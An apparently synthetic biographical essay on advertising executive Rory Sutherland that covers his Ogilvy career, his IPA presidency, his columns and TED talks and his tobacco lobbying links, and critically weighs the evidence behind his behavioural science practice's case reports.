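# Rory Sutherland's career: from classics and teaching to Ogilvy and behavioural science

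## From Cambridge to vice-chairman: the career record

Rory Sutherland, born in 1965, is a British advertising executive who has spent almost his whole working life at Ogilvy, which was called Ogilvy & Mather for most of his time there. David Ogilvy founded the agency group in New York in 1948, and the holding company WPP now owns it. Sutherland wrote advertisements there, then managed the people who wrote them, and became vice-chairman of the UK group in 2005. Outside advertising, he is known for arguing that companies and governments misunderstand how people choose, and that a small change in wording or presentation can achieve more than an expensive change to the product. He has made that case as president of the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), the trade body of British agencies, in a column for *The Spectator*, in his books, and through a behavioural science unit he co-founded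 at Ogilvy.

In an advertising agency, an account handler deals with the client from day to day, a planner researches customers and sets a campaign's strategy, and a copywriter writes the words of the advertisements. A creative director supervises the copywriters and the art directors, who look after the visual side, and is responsible for their work. Direct marketing is advertising that asks a named or reachable person for a response the advertiser can count, such as a reply or a sale. Behavioural economics studies how people's choices differ from those a fully informed, consistent decision-maker would make. Behavioural science is a broader mix of psychology, behavioural economics and related fields that practitioners use to explain and change behaviour. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without banning options or much changing their cost. Richard Thaler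 and Cass Sunstein popularised the term with their 2008 book *Nudge*.

Nearly every date in Sutherland's career before 2005 comes from Sutherland himself, through interviews he gave many years later and speaker biographies that he seems to have written. He tells these stories for laughs, and not always the same way, but the outline holds up. He became a graduate trainee in September 1988, a copywriter in 1990, creative director in 1997 and vice-chairman of the UK group in 2005.

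### School, Cambridge and a year of Latin

Sutherland grew up in Usk, a small town in Monmouthshire, where his parents ran a business from home, buying, restoring and renting out property. He went to Monmouth School, took A levels in Latin, Greek and Maths, and in 1984 began studying classics at Christ's College, Cambridge. He graduated with a 2:2, a lower second-class degree, according to *Dancing to a different beat*, Potter's profile of him for Warwick Business School's magazine. Sutherland has since taken up the cause of graduates with a 2:2, and once used his column to invite them to apply to Ogilvy.

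Sutherland then spent a probationary year teaching at a grammar school in Aylesbury, according to *Rory Sutherland*, a member profile on the website of D&AD, the British design and advertising awards body. Potter says he taught Latin. Holmes's interview from about 2012, also titled *Rory Sutherland*, traces his rise from "unlikely beginnings as a classics teacher". That description is roughly right about the subject, but it makes a single year of teaching sound like a first career.

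Even the single year Sutherland spent in teaching is a little unclear. He told Goodman in *The Way I See It*, an interview he gave at 45, that he had "briefly trained to be a teacher", and the education publisher Tes credits him with a teaching qualification in its summary of a careers video he made. His three-year degree began in 1984, so it ended in 1987, and he was at Ogilvy by September 1988, which leaves one academic year. A new state school teacher then would normally have needed two, one for the certificate and another on probation. A training year with a placement at Aylesbury would fit the dates, though "probationary" would then be a loose description of it.

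His reasons for leaving vary in tone more than in substance. According to the D&AD profile, he had no problem with the pupils but found the staff room and the staff car park too depressing to bear. He mentioned the cars to Goodman too, and said he had suddenly seen himself heading for a life spent entirely in educational institutions. The schoolmasters he had admired at Monmouth had come to teaching after serving in the Second World War, and he thought they were impressive because they had done something else first. The Tes summary differs slightly in saying that he "didn't want to teach immediately", which suggests he might have gone back.

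### The wrong jobs first

In Digiday's *Ogilvy’s Rory Sutherland on playing the long game in advertising*, a first-person account from 2017, Sutherland says he was already considering advertising by the age of ten, before he went into teaching. He told Goodman that he and his brother used to fight over the *Sunday Times* colour supplement to read the advertisements, particularly those by the London agency Collett Dickenson Pearce. In 1988 he applied to the graduate schemes of about six agencies, but only Ogilvy & Mather Direct, the group's direct marketing arm, took him.

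Sutherland entered direct marketing because it was the only opening he had, and that accident shaped what came later. Direct marketers counted the coupons and phone calls that came back, so they could see that one version of an advertisement beat another without being able to say why. Sutherland told Potter, for example, that when people were invited to take up a credit card, the layout of the application form affected the response more than the interest rate did. He gave no figures and was looking back a couple of decades, but the example is typical of what he says he noticed long before he had heard of behavioural economics.

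His first two years at the agency went badly, though sources differ on how. Advertising Week's *Rory Sutherland*, a 2015 speaker biography, says he spent 18 months as the world's worst account handler, so disorganised that he got the date wrong for a time management course the agency had booked him on. Sutherland told Digiday that the planning department fired him in 1989 over a personal disagreement, and that this was the lowest point of his career. According to Potter, he held both jobs, spending 18 months as an account man and then working as a planner until he fell out with his boss. Sutherland left, applying at the same time for a junior copywriter's job in the creative department, and was back two days later.

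Potter's order is probably right, since it fits both stories, but the dates don't quite add up. Eighteen months from September 1988 runs to March 1990. The Advertising Week biography gives June 1990 for the move to copywriting, which leaves about three months for planning and rules out a sacking in 1989. Perhaps the 18 months cover both jobs. Tes gives him two years in planning and no account handling. All of these accounts date from more than fifteen years after the events, so there is little reason to trust any one of them on the detail. They agree on where he ended up, and D&AD also gives 1990 for his start as a copywriter.

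Sutherland had wanted to work in the creative department from the start. Each recruit on the training scheme spent a fortnight there, and he described his to Goodman as a road-to-Damascus moment. He now thinks the sacking did him good. He told Digiday that if he had stayed on as a planner, he might have ended up earning too much to afford the move to creative work.

### Copywriter

As a junior copywriter, Sutherland worked on American Express, Royal Mail and Microsoft. He told Goodman that Microsoft was so little known in Britain that, for about three months, the first five minutes of every briefing were spent explaining who the company was. WWF's *The New Sweet Spot*, the page for his talk at a TEDx event run by the conservation charity, has a longer client list that includes BT, Compaq, IBM, BUPA, easyJet and Unilever.

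When Holmes asked Sutherland which of his campaigns made him proud, he chose a 1990s mailing for American Express. It went to senior retailers whose shops did not accept the card. Each received a hardback copy of *Pride and Prejudice*, with a bookmark listing reasons they might be biased against the card. Two days later came *Sense and Sensibility*, with reasons to think again, and then *Persuasion*, with reasons to meet a sales representative. The mailing was a clear example of direct marketing, with a short list of known people, one request, and a response the agency could count. Sutherland did not tell Holmes how many retailers responded.

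The Microsoft story is harder to judge. Sutherland says that he and his art director, Mike Simm, suggested that Microsoft sell its Office software with a modem, the device that then connected a computer to the telephone line, so that customers could share files over the internet. He told Goodman this was in 1992 and said the suggestion had earned the pair "a few smug 'told you so' points". The D&AD profile dates it to early 1993 and adds that the idea eventually reached some people at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, who "rightly decided it was a very silly idea indeed".

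Both versions appear to come from Sutherland, and both date from a time when everyone knew how the internet had turned out. Neither is supported by a dated proposal or by any comment from Simm or anyone at Microsoft. But he names a colleague who could contradict him, tells one version at his own expense, and had an unusual reason to be thinking about the internet, having first used it in 1987 through his brother, an academic. The dates in the two versions may be only a few months apart, which is a small discrepancy for such an old memory. It seems reasonable to believe that he made the suggestion around the turn of 1993. It is less clear how far he had worked it out or how seriously Microsoft took it, and a recollection of this kind is not enough to show that Ogilvy foresaw the commercial internet. He told Holmes a similar story about Groupon, the group-discount site, which he said his team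 had "effectively invented" about seven years earlier in answer to a client's brief. That story has even less support, because he names no client or colleague and, by his own account, the idea came to nothing.

Awards are firmer evidence than anecdotes, but his came late. D&AD lists three under his name. Two are from 2009, in the catalogue and writing categories, for "It's a Boy/It's a Girl", a piece for the pram maker Silver Cross. The third, from 2011, is for a commemorative plate. By then he had been vice-chairman for several years.

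### Creative director

Sutherland was promoted quickly in the mid-1990s. He became head of copy in 1995 according to Potter, or in 1996 according to D&AD. Both date his appointment as creative director to 1997, as do the Advertising Week and WWF biographies. The date of 2001, which also circulates online, is almost certainly wrong, because D&AD says he was closely involved as creative director when Ogilvy & Mather Direct relaunched as OgilvyOne Worldwide in 1997. The Media Leader's *Ogilvy Reconfigures* reported the name change along with the company's promise to give clients more help in winning and keeping customers.

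The sources give different dates for Sutherland's next promotion, to executive creative director. Advertising Week and WWF give 1998, but they print versions of the same text and so count as one source. D&AD gives 2002. Its profile describes the vice-chairmanship as recent and leaves out the IPA presidency, to which his fellow members elected him in 2009, so it was probably written between 2005 and 2009. That makes it the closest of the three in time to the promotion, which slightly favours 2002. Sutherland also told Holmes that in about 2002 he stopped trying to be proud of his own work and started being proud of other people's, which fits a promotion that year but doesn't prove one.

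That year Sutherland also had what he described to Goodman as his worst experience in advertising. Ogilvy had a global campaign ready for the accountancy firm Andersen, built around the single word "how". A week before the launch, Andersen postponed it because of events in the Houston office, which turned out to be the Enron scandal. The only creative work that ever ran was a letter by Sutherland telling Andersen's clients that the firm had effectively ceased to operate.

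### Vice-chairman

Marketing Week reported Sutherland's 2005 appointment at the time. *Ogilvy seeks rejuvenation in unitary team* (2005), published on 8 December, covers a reorganisation by Gary Leih, who had become chairman of Ogilvy's UK group seven months earlier. Leih put eleven companies under one board of 16 partners and gave the main advertising agency and OgilvyOne a joint management and creative structure. Sutherland was already vice-chairman of OgilvyOne Worldwide and its "creative supremo", in the magazine's phrase. The merger of the two structures made him vice-chairman of the whole group.

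Agencies had long kept direct marketing apart from the more glamorous business of television and press campaigns, and one unnamed agency boss told Marketing Week that most paid only lip-service to joining the two. Leih was putting Sutherland, who came from the direct side, near the top of the combined group but not in charge of it. Paul Jackson became chief executive of the advertising agency, and two managing directors from OgilvyOne, Mike Dodds and Guy Lambert, took charge of the business across both. That presumably suited Sutherland, who told Goodman that he hated "man-management in all its forms". His own biography attributes the promotion to his improved timekeeping.

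He kept a creative post alongside the new one, at least for a while. In June 2010 Cambridge Judge Business School's podcast notice, *Rory Sutherland, OgilvyOne* (2010), described him as executive creative director and vice-chairman of OgilvyOne London. When Goodman asked why he had spent his whole career with Ogilvy, he answered "Cowardice". He gave Digiday a longer answer, saying that he had had good managers, that the firm rewarded people who stayed, and that he had in effect done five different jobs there before founding the behavioural science unit.

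Sources from 2026 disagree about his present title. AdNews' *The agency finance department is 'stifling' creativity* (2026), a report of a speech he gave on 6 August, calls him vice chairman at Ogilvy London. eCommerce Expo's *Rory Sutherland*, the speaker page for an event in London on 23 and 24 September, lists him as "Vice Chairman, Ogilvy UK" and jokingly describes the title as "attractively vague". The Marketing Society's *Rory Sutherland* includes the same joke but lists him as President Emeritus of Ogilvy Consulting, the group's advisory business.

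Ogilvy's own listing agrees with the Marketing Society. In late November 2026, *Our Team*, the page that introduces Ogilvy's UK leadership, gave his title as "President Emeritus, Ogilvy Consulting". An employer's current listing should outrank a conference programme, and the Expo's page was already online in April, so it may be out of date. The biography under the new title on Ogilvy's page is also outdated, since it still lists *Alchemy*, his second book, as due in March 2019. But the page also lists the group's present chief executive, James Murphy, so Ogilvy has kept the names and posts more up to date than the text beneath them. President Emeritus is therefore the title to use. Ogilvy gives no date for the change, and "emeritus" need not mean that he has retired, since the same page describes him as still working with the consulting practice's psychology graduates.

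## Advocate of behavioural economics: the IPA, The Spectator, TED and social media

### The IPA presidency

Sutherland became president of the IPA in April 2009, during a recession. The following week, *Claire Beale on Advertising* (Beale, 2009) reported his election in *The Independent* and gave his term as two years, so Wikipedia's dates of 2008 and 2012 both look wrong. Forecasters expected British advertising to shrink by 9 per cent that year. Beale thought his background suited the moment. He was the IPA's first president to have made advertisements himself, and he had made them in direct marketing, where clients could measure the results.

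In his first speech as president, Sutherland asked agencies to charge for the value of their ideas instead of the hours they took, to stop fighting one another over small territories, and to work together on social problems. Beale's account of the speech does not mention behavioural economics. But that autumn Hull, the IPA's consultant head of marketing, recalled in her article *Behavioural Economics* that he had been promising great things of the subject ever since the speech. By October it was the main focus of his presidency.

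Sutherland (2009) made his case for it that month in *Why advertising needs behavioural economics*, an article in the trade magazine *Campaign*. He argued that each branch of marketing had made up a model of persuasion to suit whatever it measured, so the branches shared no account of how people behave and spent most of their time on "snarky infighting". Behavioural economics could give them a shared account, he wrote, with a vocabulary that a board or a ministry would take seriously. He was also open about the commercial motive, which was that it would help agencies "better justify (and charge for)" ideas they were already having.

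*Nudge* had converted Sutherland to behavioural economics, particularly its account of a pension plan called Save More Tomorrow. Savers agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, so their take-home pay never falls. The plan gets round loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. "Why didn't a marketer or an agency come up with this idea?" Sutherland asked. He answered that advertising people knew about loss aversion by instinct but had no name for it. Sutherland (2014) was harsher five years later in *This Thing For Which We Have No Name*, calling the industry "disgracefully bad" for never having tried to write down what it knew.

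The *Campaign* article then listed nine principles, with examples that a copywriter could have used immediately. For example, a company that wants its customers to pay by debit card should describe the price difference as a surcharge for credit cards rather than a discount for debit cards. The evidence behind the examples is uneven. Some rest on experiments, such as one in which people who paid more for a drink that promised mental sharpness did better on tests. Another is an anecdote about a man who sold Rolls-Royces at a yacht show, where $500,000 seemed like a bargain.

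Sutherland wanted agencies to apply these tricks beyond their advertisements. He thought they should advise clients on every contact with a customer and explain to boards how to lay out a range of products so that people could choose more easily. A new brief, he proposed, should start with a workshop where all the client's agencies would decide which channel should reach the customer first and what each channel was for. Adopting all of this would have made agencies more like management consultants.

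In October the IPA held a sell-out launch for senior members at the RSA, the London society for arts and manufactures. According to Hull, the psychologist Nick Chater and Matt Grist of the RSA explained the science, and then Sutherland and Nick Southgate, a former planner whom the IPA had hired as its resident expert, applied it to advertising. Hull promised three months of seminars and workshops, with training to follow in 2010. The IPA also published a short introduction, *Behavioural Economics: Red Hot or Red Herring?*, which it describes on its page as the first in a series. *We're All Choice Architects Now* followed in 2010.

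Hull's article also suggests why members were so keen. She wrote that the subject offered scientific evidence for judgements about people that the industry had "already proved adept in". Being told they had been right all along gave agencies little reason to check the claims. Hull repeated, for example, Sutherland's claim that roadside signs showing drivers a smiling or frowning face are twice as effective as speed cameras. He had used the same figure on stage in July, and a vaguer version appeared in *Campaign*. None of the three versions cites a study.

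The programme continued after Sutherland's term ended, when he and Southgate wrote *Behavioural Economics in Action*. It set out seven principles and the five strategies that agencies were using most successfully. According to Research Live's *IPA launches behavioural economics guide*, the strategies came from six years of papers for the IPA Effectiveness Awards. Agencies write those papers to show that their campaigns worked, so the papers are a good source of examples but don't show how often the same strategies fail.

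In an interview with Goodman during his presidency, Sutherland proposed a unit for measuring change in advertising, the Pollitt, presumably named after Stanley Pollitt, who helped to invent the planner's job in the 1960s. He said he would give himself at least 0.05 of a Pollitt for getting British advertising people to take behavioural economics seriously, adding, "It's a start." The events and publications support that modest claim. They show that he got the subject onto the industry's agenda, but not how many agencies changed the way they worked.

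### The Wiki Man

By 31 May 2008, Sutherland was also writing a column called "The Wiki Man" for *The Spectator*, a conservative weekly, which billed it as a fortnightly column on technology and the web. The Spectator's *Livestream* (2026), a notice for an evening with him that July, dates the column's launch to "nearly two decades" earlier, which fits a start in 2008 or slightly before. The column therefore predates his first book, also called *The Wiki Man*, which appeared in 2011. According to an author note in the magazine *Behavioral Scientist*, the book's price on Amazon ranges from £1.96 to £2,345.54 because of the algorithm.

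Even the early columns were less about gadgets than their billing suggests. In *The Wiki Man* for 31 May, Sutherland (2008) opened with the pompous prose of people who used to send reviews to *The Good Food Guide*, and remarked that professional writers once had little to fear from amateurs. Two weeks later Sutherland, then 42, took up Douglas Adams's theory that our reaction to an invention depends on how old we were when it appeared. The theory separates inventions that predate our tenth birthday, which we treat as mere infrastructure, from those of the next thirty years, which excite us, and those that appear after we turn 40. Both columns are about how people respond to technology, and Sutherland went on to the related question of how they respond to prices, queues and taxes.

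He took that step gradually, and his 2015 biography for Advertising Week still called him the magazine's technology correspondent. By 2026, The Spectator's page of his columns included pieces on state pensions, railway stations, the property market and how to tax tourists. In the piece on tourist taxes, he argued for a flat charge, perhaps £10 a night in London, instead of a percentage of the bill. A £10 charge adds 20% to the price of a £50 room but only 2% to that of a £500 room, so it would steer visitors towards better hotels. This is ordinary price theory, which the economists he likes to tease would accept.

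In another 2026 column, Sutherland returned to a favourite device, the "paceometer", which was created by the cognitive scientists Eyal Peer and Eyal Gamliel and shows speed as minutes per ten miles. Over ten miles, going from 20 to 30 miles an hour saves ten minutes, while going from 70 to 80 saves just over one. The arithmetic is right, and most drivers would not guess it from a speedometer. This is one of Sutherland's most useful examples, because readers can check the claim themselves and the change in presentation gives people better information.

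### The TED talks

Sutherland's TED talks took the same ideas to a much larger public. TED runs conferences of short talks and puts the recordings online for free. By mid-2024, his first talk had about 3.6 million views on TED's website, his second 1.3 million and his third 3.3 million.

Sutherland gave the talk *Life lessons from an ad man* at TEDGlobal in Oxford in July 2009, three months into his IPA presidency. He argued that if the world is to have fewer material goods for the sake of the environment, people can either accept being poorer or get more of their satisfaction from intangible value, which depends on how they see a thing. He said advertising creates this kind of value and so deserves a better reputation. He added that most problems are problems of perception only "once you reach a basic level of wealth".

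His main example was Diamond Shreddies. Hunter Somerville, an intern at Ogilvy's Canadian office, had relaunched a square breakfast cereal by turning it 45 degrees and presenting it as a new diamond shape. Sutherland called this a work of genius and showed film of a researcher asking people to compare the two shapes. He gave no sales figures. The film shows that people will discuss a difference that does not exist, though the only taster whose verdict he played preferred the square.

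*Sweat the small stuff* (Sutherland, 2010), a talk at a TED event in London that April, argued that expensive and showy solutions often hide simpler ones that work better. *Perspective is everything* (2011), given at TEDxAthens that December, had the boldest thesis of the three talks, that our circumstances may matter less to our happiness than the way we see them. Sutherland said that pensioners and the young unemployed both have too much time and too little money, yet pensioners are much happier because they believe they chose their situation. Choice may well be part of the reason, but their circumstances also differ, since a pensioner has an income for life and need not look for work.

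The post office example in the same talk is better. Britain's post office delivered 98 per cent of first-class letters the next day, and according to Sutherland the effort to reach 99 per cent nearly broke the organisation. But the public thought the figure was 50 or 60 per cent. Telling people the truth would have improved their opinion of the post more than another percentage point would have. He gave no source for the numbers, but the reasoning holds wherever a service is much better than its reputation.

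In the 2009 *Campaign* article, Sutherland asked whether patients would be more likely to finish a course of antibiotics if the last few pills were a different colour. In the 2011 Athens talk, he presented the idea as a finding, saying that the likelihood of finishing "is much greater" with a milestone in the middle. He mentioned no trial on either occasion, though the idea is cheap and well worth testing.

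### Frederick the Great's potatoes

Sutherland's fullest story at Oxford was about Frederick the Great, king of Prussia from 1740 to 1786. Frederick wanted his subjects to grow potatoes as a second staple, so that a bad wheat harvest would not mean famine. In Sutherland's telling, Frederick first tried to make growing them compulsory, and the peasants replied that even dogs would not eat them. He then declared the potato a royal vegetable and planted a patch under guard, but secretly told the guards not to watch it too closely. The peasants reasoned that anything worth guarding was worth stealing, and were soon growing potatoes all over the country.

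Some of this is true. Deutsches Historisches Museum's *A Brief History of the Potato* (2026) counts 15 surviving decrees in which Frederick promoted the crop, the first from April 1746, during a famine in Pomerania. He also sent a cartload of seed potatoes. The people who received them did not know what to do with them and threw them to the dogs, which refused them. Frederick responded by adding more detailed growing instructions to his later decrees, along with evidence of the crop's benefits.

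There are no guards in the museum's account. Jürgen Luh, the historian at the foundation that looks after the Prussian palaces, calls the story of the guarded garden nonsense in The Independent's *Many Germans believe Frederick the Great brought potatoes to the country* (2025). The French tell the same story about the scientist Parmentier, whose guards went home at night, and the Greeks tell it about their early statesman Kapodistrias. Sutherland told his audience that he had heard it about several other kings and had settled on Frederick after "a bit of historical research". He should have been suspicious, because a story told about so many people is usually a legend.

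Historians agree less on when Prussians adopted the potato. Luh says they ignored the decrees and the crop became widespread only after 1815, nearly thirty years after Frederick's death. Yet the museum quotes an encyclopaedia of 1785 that described the potato as almost native to the region. Neither date supports the story of the guards. The British Academy's *Who invented the potato?* credits nameless peasant farmers with adapting the plant to Europe. They were growing it in their kitchen gardens in the sixteenth century.

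Sutherland's lesson, that people want a thing more when it seems scarce or forbidden, could still be right, but it needs other evidence, because the best-documented part of the potato episode is a government handing out seed and instructions. In the talk he used the story only as an illustration, and he treated such stories lightly. He said of a similar tale about Atatürk and the veil, "I can't verify that fully, but it does not matter." Accuracy mattered more in his *Campaign* article three months later, because there he stated as fact that the potato's change of fortune was "due mainly" to its royal status, and urged agencies to take this kind of knowledge to ministers.

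### Politics and tobacco

Sutherland told Goodman that he stood "squarely on the liberal (libertarian to US readers) right". He named Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher among his heroes, and said he held these politics because competition produces stranger and more inventive solutions than governments do. In a 2026 column he placed himself in "the Terry-Thomas wing of the Conservative party", after the film actor who specialised in playing cads, and said that Britain needed more chancers. These views are consistent with his professional ones, since someone who thinks persuasion usually works better than compulsion will tend to look for a nudge before a law.

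They also led him into the argument over tobacco. The fullest record is hostile: TobaccoTactics' *Rory Sutherland*, an entry on a website about the tobacco industry that researchers at the University of Bath run. It lists him among the founders of a lobby group called the Common Sense Alliance, which had the backing of British American Tobacco and opposed plain cigarette packets, as well as taxes on fatty food and nutritional labelling. The group's own website introduced him as a former IPA president and left out his post at Ogilvy, whose parent agency had worked for tobacco companies since the early 1950s. (TobaccoTactics makes a slip here too, and calls him Ogilvy's chairman.)

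In October 2012 Sutherland argued in *Campaign* against plain packaging, which replaces a cigarette maker's colours and logos with a standard design. His main point was that a company with a brand to protect has to care what goes into its product, while one without clear branding need only obey the law. He also warned of smuggling, compared the policy to communist central planning, and suggested that driving smoking underground might make it seem "more James Dean than ever". TobaccoTactics identifies the smuggling point as a known industry argument and treats the other two as rhetoric.

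The hostage argument is the most interesting of them and fits his general view of what brands are for, but it is weaker against plain packaging as governments adopted it. Australia, the first country to require plain packets, let manufacturers keep the brand name in a standard typeface, so smokers could still tell whose cigarettes they were buying.

A few months earlier he had written in praise of nicotine for the business publisher Raconteur, calling it "the addiction of choice for the industrious person" and saying that nearly all great composers had smoked. He asked for the drug's harms and benefits to be weighed properly and ended with a plea for e-cigarettes. TobaccoTactics calls the article ironic but complains that it makes sweeping claims without evidence and omits the dangers of smoking. The complaint about evidence is fair, because a great many men smoked in the centuries when those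 composers lived, so their smoking is weak evidence of nicotine's benefits.

His ties to the lobby group do not fully explain his views. TobaccoTactics itself notes that he had been defending the right to smoke in talks long before he joined, and it records no payment to him. He had also opened the Athens talk by saying that his own e-cigarette had given him "untold happiness". Ogilvy's British agency also produced an anti-smoking campaign, which won a gold award at Cannes in 2007 from a jury that Sutherland chaired. Still, readers of his articles on the subject were entitled to know about the agency's clients and the lobby group's backer.

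### TikTok

Sutherland became most widely known late in his career, and by accident. According to Vernon and Lepitak, in *Why Rory Sutherland Has Become an Unlikely TikTok Influencer*, a young fan who had discovered him through podcasts set up a TikTok account to share clips of his interviews, apparently in November 2023. The first clip was about Japanese toilets. Within about a year the account had more than 160 clips, 208,000 followers and 2.2 million likes. By then, Vernon and Lepitak write, Ogilvy had "wrestled control" of it, though they don't explain how. Sutherland said he didn't fully understand TikTok.

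City AM's *Rory Sutherland*, an interview he gave at 59, identifies the fan as a film student and reports that strangers were now stopping Sutherland for selfies in Greggs, the bakery chain. He thought he had "the right level of fame", which he put at one request per airport or railway station. He said his audience was mostly entrepreneurs and curious young people, and he was glad because marketing needed a wider range of recruits and he was "preaching the marketing gospel".

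The clips suit Sutherland because he has always told short, self-contained stories, and a clip has even less room for a source than a TED talk. He has called himself an impresario of behavioural science rather than a scientist, and that seems the right way to interpret his audience numbers. They measure how well he attracts an audience, as he also did with his story about the guarded potatoes.

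## Ogilvy's behavioural science practice and the evidence for its work

Ogilvy launched a behavioural science unit called #OgilvyChange in March 2012, about a year after Sutherland's IPA presidency ended, and later renamed it the Behavioural Science Practice. Sutherland ran it with Jez Groom, the agency's director of strategy integration. Groom had joined Ogilvy in October 2011 after setting up and selling his own communications agency, according to Advertising Week.

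Daily Research News Online's *O&M UK launches new Behavioural Sciences Practice* (2012) reported that, at the launch, Ogilvy promised clients "the largest, most active community of behavioural experts in the world" and said it would consult academics at the London School of Economics and Warwick. Research Live's *Sutherland to lead Ogilvy behavioural science practice* described the product as "behavioural interventions" in the real world. In practice, the work has included rewriting call scripts, redesigning web forms and painting shop shutters, as well as making advertisements. Groom said small nuances could unlock value "often at disproportionate cost", presumably meaning disproportionately low cost.

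Sutherland explained the method with the rule "start with the coupon", which he had learned as a young man from Drayton Bird, a veteran of direct marketing. The coupon was the slip that a reader cut out of an advertisement and posted back, so a copywriter who started with it had to decide what the reader was supposed to do before writing anything else. #OgilvyChange would treat any marketing problem the same way, by naming the behaviour to change, or the choice it wanted someone to make, and working backwards to what might bring it about.

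One example is Groom's *The Times*, a case report. Case reports describe a single project, are usually written by the people who did it, and often have no comparison group. The newspaper wanted casual buyers to become annual subscribers. The team started by examining the act of subscribing, whereas an agency might have started with an advertisement praising the journalism. They found that the paper's six different packs made it hard to choose.

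Groom left to found a rival, Cowry Consulting, in 2016, according to The FS Forum's *Jez Groom*. Sam Tatam was behavioural strategy director under the old name and a consulting partner in the practice by 2020. Dan Bennett was its UK lead by 2023 and still headed it in 2025. Sutherland's role seems to have shrunk from running the practice to promoting it. A biography from about 2016 says he "co-heads" a team of psychology graduates, while the 2026 version says only that he "works with" them. He writes forewords for the practice's annual collections of case reports.

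Some of those graduates arrived through a summer school. In Ogilvy Consulting's *The Behavioural Science Annual 2023* (2023), Bennett describes pairing a behavioural scientist with a campaign's planner, and says the practice has completed thousands of projects. The varied projects in Ogilvy Consulting's *Annual 2020* (2020) include attempts to reduce fly-tipping by renaming it and to reduce public urination in Paris by turning it into a sport.

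### Nudgestock

The practice also organises a festival, Nudgestock, which Sutherland hosts. Bristow's *#ogilvychange, Yale University and the UK Cabinet Office* records that it began in 2013 as one day of Digital Shoreditch, a London conference. It later moved to Folkestone on the Kent coast. Ogilvy's *Live From #Nudgestock2019* (2019) describes a clifftop pavilion, drinks and ice cream stalls. Speakers in the first seven years included Richard Thaler, the political strategist Dominic Cummings and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of nudging.

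Covid-19 forced the 2020 festival online. Ogilvy's *What's Next*, a set of slides about the event, advertises a jump from 450 people to "120,000+". The planning notes in the same file describe the larger figure as views, which could count the same person more than once, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both come from Ogilvy, whose *Conversations That Matter* (2020) puts the usual seaside attendance at about 400. For 2021, when the speakers included Daniel Kahneman and John Cleese, AdHugger's *Nudgestock, the World’s Biggest Behavioural Science Festival, Streams Live on June 10th* gives more than 40,000 online attendees. That number probably came from Ogilvy as well, but even a fraction of it would be far more people than ever went to Folkestone.

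After a third year online, Nudgestock returned to a live audience in July 2023 at the Old Truman Brewery in London, as LBB's *World’s Biggest Behavioural Science Festival Nudgestock 2023 Returns Live to London* (2023) announced. The programme has always mixed research with showmanship. In 2024, when the theme was time, the economist Nava Ashraf spoke about devices that help people save, and the neuroscientist Tara Swart spoke about "the power of manifestation".

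Nudgestock's theme on 27 June 2025 was power. LBB reported that Sutherland would appear with Michael Gove, the former cabinet minister who is his editor at *The Spectator*. In May 2026 Ogilvy was inviting people to register interest in a "bigger, bolder" Nudgestock that year, but had not announced a date, a venue or any speakers. There seem to be no later reports of a 2026 festival.

### A call centre, some shutters and a software company

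The practice's most repeated result, and the hardest to check, is "tripling the sales rate of a call centre" by adding a few sentences to the script. The claim appears in the FS Forum's profile of Sutherland, who joined that network in 2016, and in a biography that eCommerce Expo was still printing in 2026. Neither biography names the client or gives the two sales rates, the number of calls or the way the agency compared the scripts. Ogilvy seems to have published no design for the test, so this is a case report with very little detail.

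The missing details matter because a biography could say that the sales rate "tripled" whether the evidence was weak or strong. In a hypothetical test, operators make 2 sales in 100 calls with the old script and 6 in another 100 with the new one. The rate has tripled, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that would fit these results, runs from about -1 to +9 percentage points, so the new script might even be slightly worse. With 1,000 calls in each group, and 20 sales against 60, the rate has also tripled, but the interval runs from about 2 to 6 points and the new script is almost certainly better.

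Even 1,000 calls would prove little if the best operators had volunteered to try the new script, or if it had been introduced during a sale. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning customers to the old or new script at random, so a difference in results can be attributed to the script.

The painted shutters are better documented. In August 2012, a year after rioters looted shops in Woolwich, south-east London, graffiti artists painted the faces of local babies on the shutters of Greens End, a shopping street. Tara Austin of Ogilvy told the BBC that babies' round cheeks and big eyes "promote a caring response". FAD Magazine's *Baby Faced Art Project to address riot-hit area by Ogilvychange* (2012) also cites the broken windows theory, which holds that visible disorder encourages more of it. According to the case report that the practice supplied for the Local Government Association's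 *Babies of the Borough*, antisocial behaviour in Woolwich then fell by about 24 per cent, and the project cost less than £10,000.

The plan was to compare public crime statistics for the area before and after the painting, according to The Blaze's *Yes, These London Businesses Hope Painting Baby Faces on Their Stores* (2012). The case report gives no comparison area, dates or number of incidents, so antisocial behaviour may have been falling across London, or may have returned to normal after an exceptionally bad year. The 24 per cent figure also covers all of Woolwich, although the babies were on one street. More direct evidence is that the paintings were still there, unvandalised, when the practice wrote its report. Ogilvy could have strengthened this evidence by choosing at random which shutters to paint and also counting the damage to the unpainted ones.

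It is also unclear whose idea the project was. The case report says the Royal Borough of Greenwich gave Ogilvy the task, but the BBC said at the time that the agency "paid for and initiated the scheme" (quoted in Lib Dem Voice's *Just the sort of thing local campaigners should be trying out*). The BBC's earlier account is more likely to be right, and it makes the shutters look less like a commission and more like an advertisement for a new business. That would not make the paintings less effective, but it would mean Ogilvy had money and reputation at stake in the result.

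A project for the software company Adobe came closer to a proper test. Adobe was losing subscribers, and its call-centre staff asked everyone who rang to cancel why they were leaving. The practice listened to hours of calls and concluded that this question led customers to talk themselves into leaving. It wrote several new scripts, each using a different principle, and tried them on live calls. In the most successful one, the agent asked, "Why did you choose Adobe in the first place?" The 2023 annual reports that retention rose by 8.84%, worth millions of dollars. The practice attributes this to priming, which it defines as the influence of subconscious cues, but that explanation fits poorly because the agent asked a direct question.

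The idea is plausible, and the practice did at least compare scripts. But it doesn't report how many calls it used, how it allocated them, or what share of callers stayed before the change. It is also unclear whether the 8.84% rise is in percentage points or relative to the old rate. Bennett's introduction to the same annual describes the result as saving "8% of churn", where churn is the share of customers who leave. A proportional rise in retention and a proportional fall in churn are about the same size only if roughly half the callers were staying before the change. Adobe's agents could also adapt the wording to suit themselves, which is sensible management but makes it less clear what was tested.

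Other reports in the annual depend on what people said about themselves. For the waste charity WRAP, the practice gave 106 families a calendar of good deeds for children to do during Ramadan, with badges and a prize, and 67% of the families reported less food waste than usual. The report mentions no comparison with families who had no calendar, and nobody seems to have weighed the waste. In a campaign for the Mayor of London, 85% of men who had seen the advertisements said they would challenge a friend's bad behaviour towards women, but many of them might have said so without seeing the advertisements.

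### What pooled studies of nudges show

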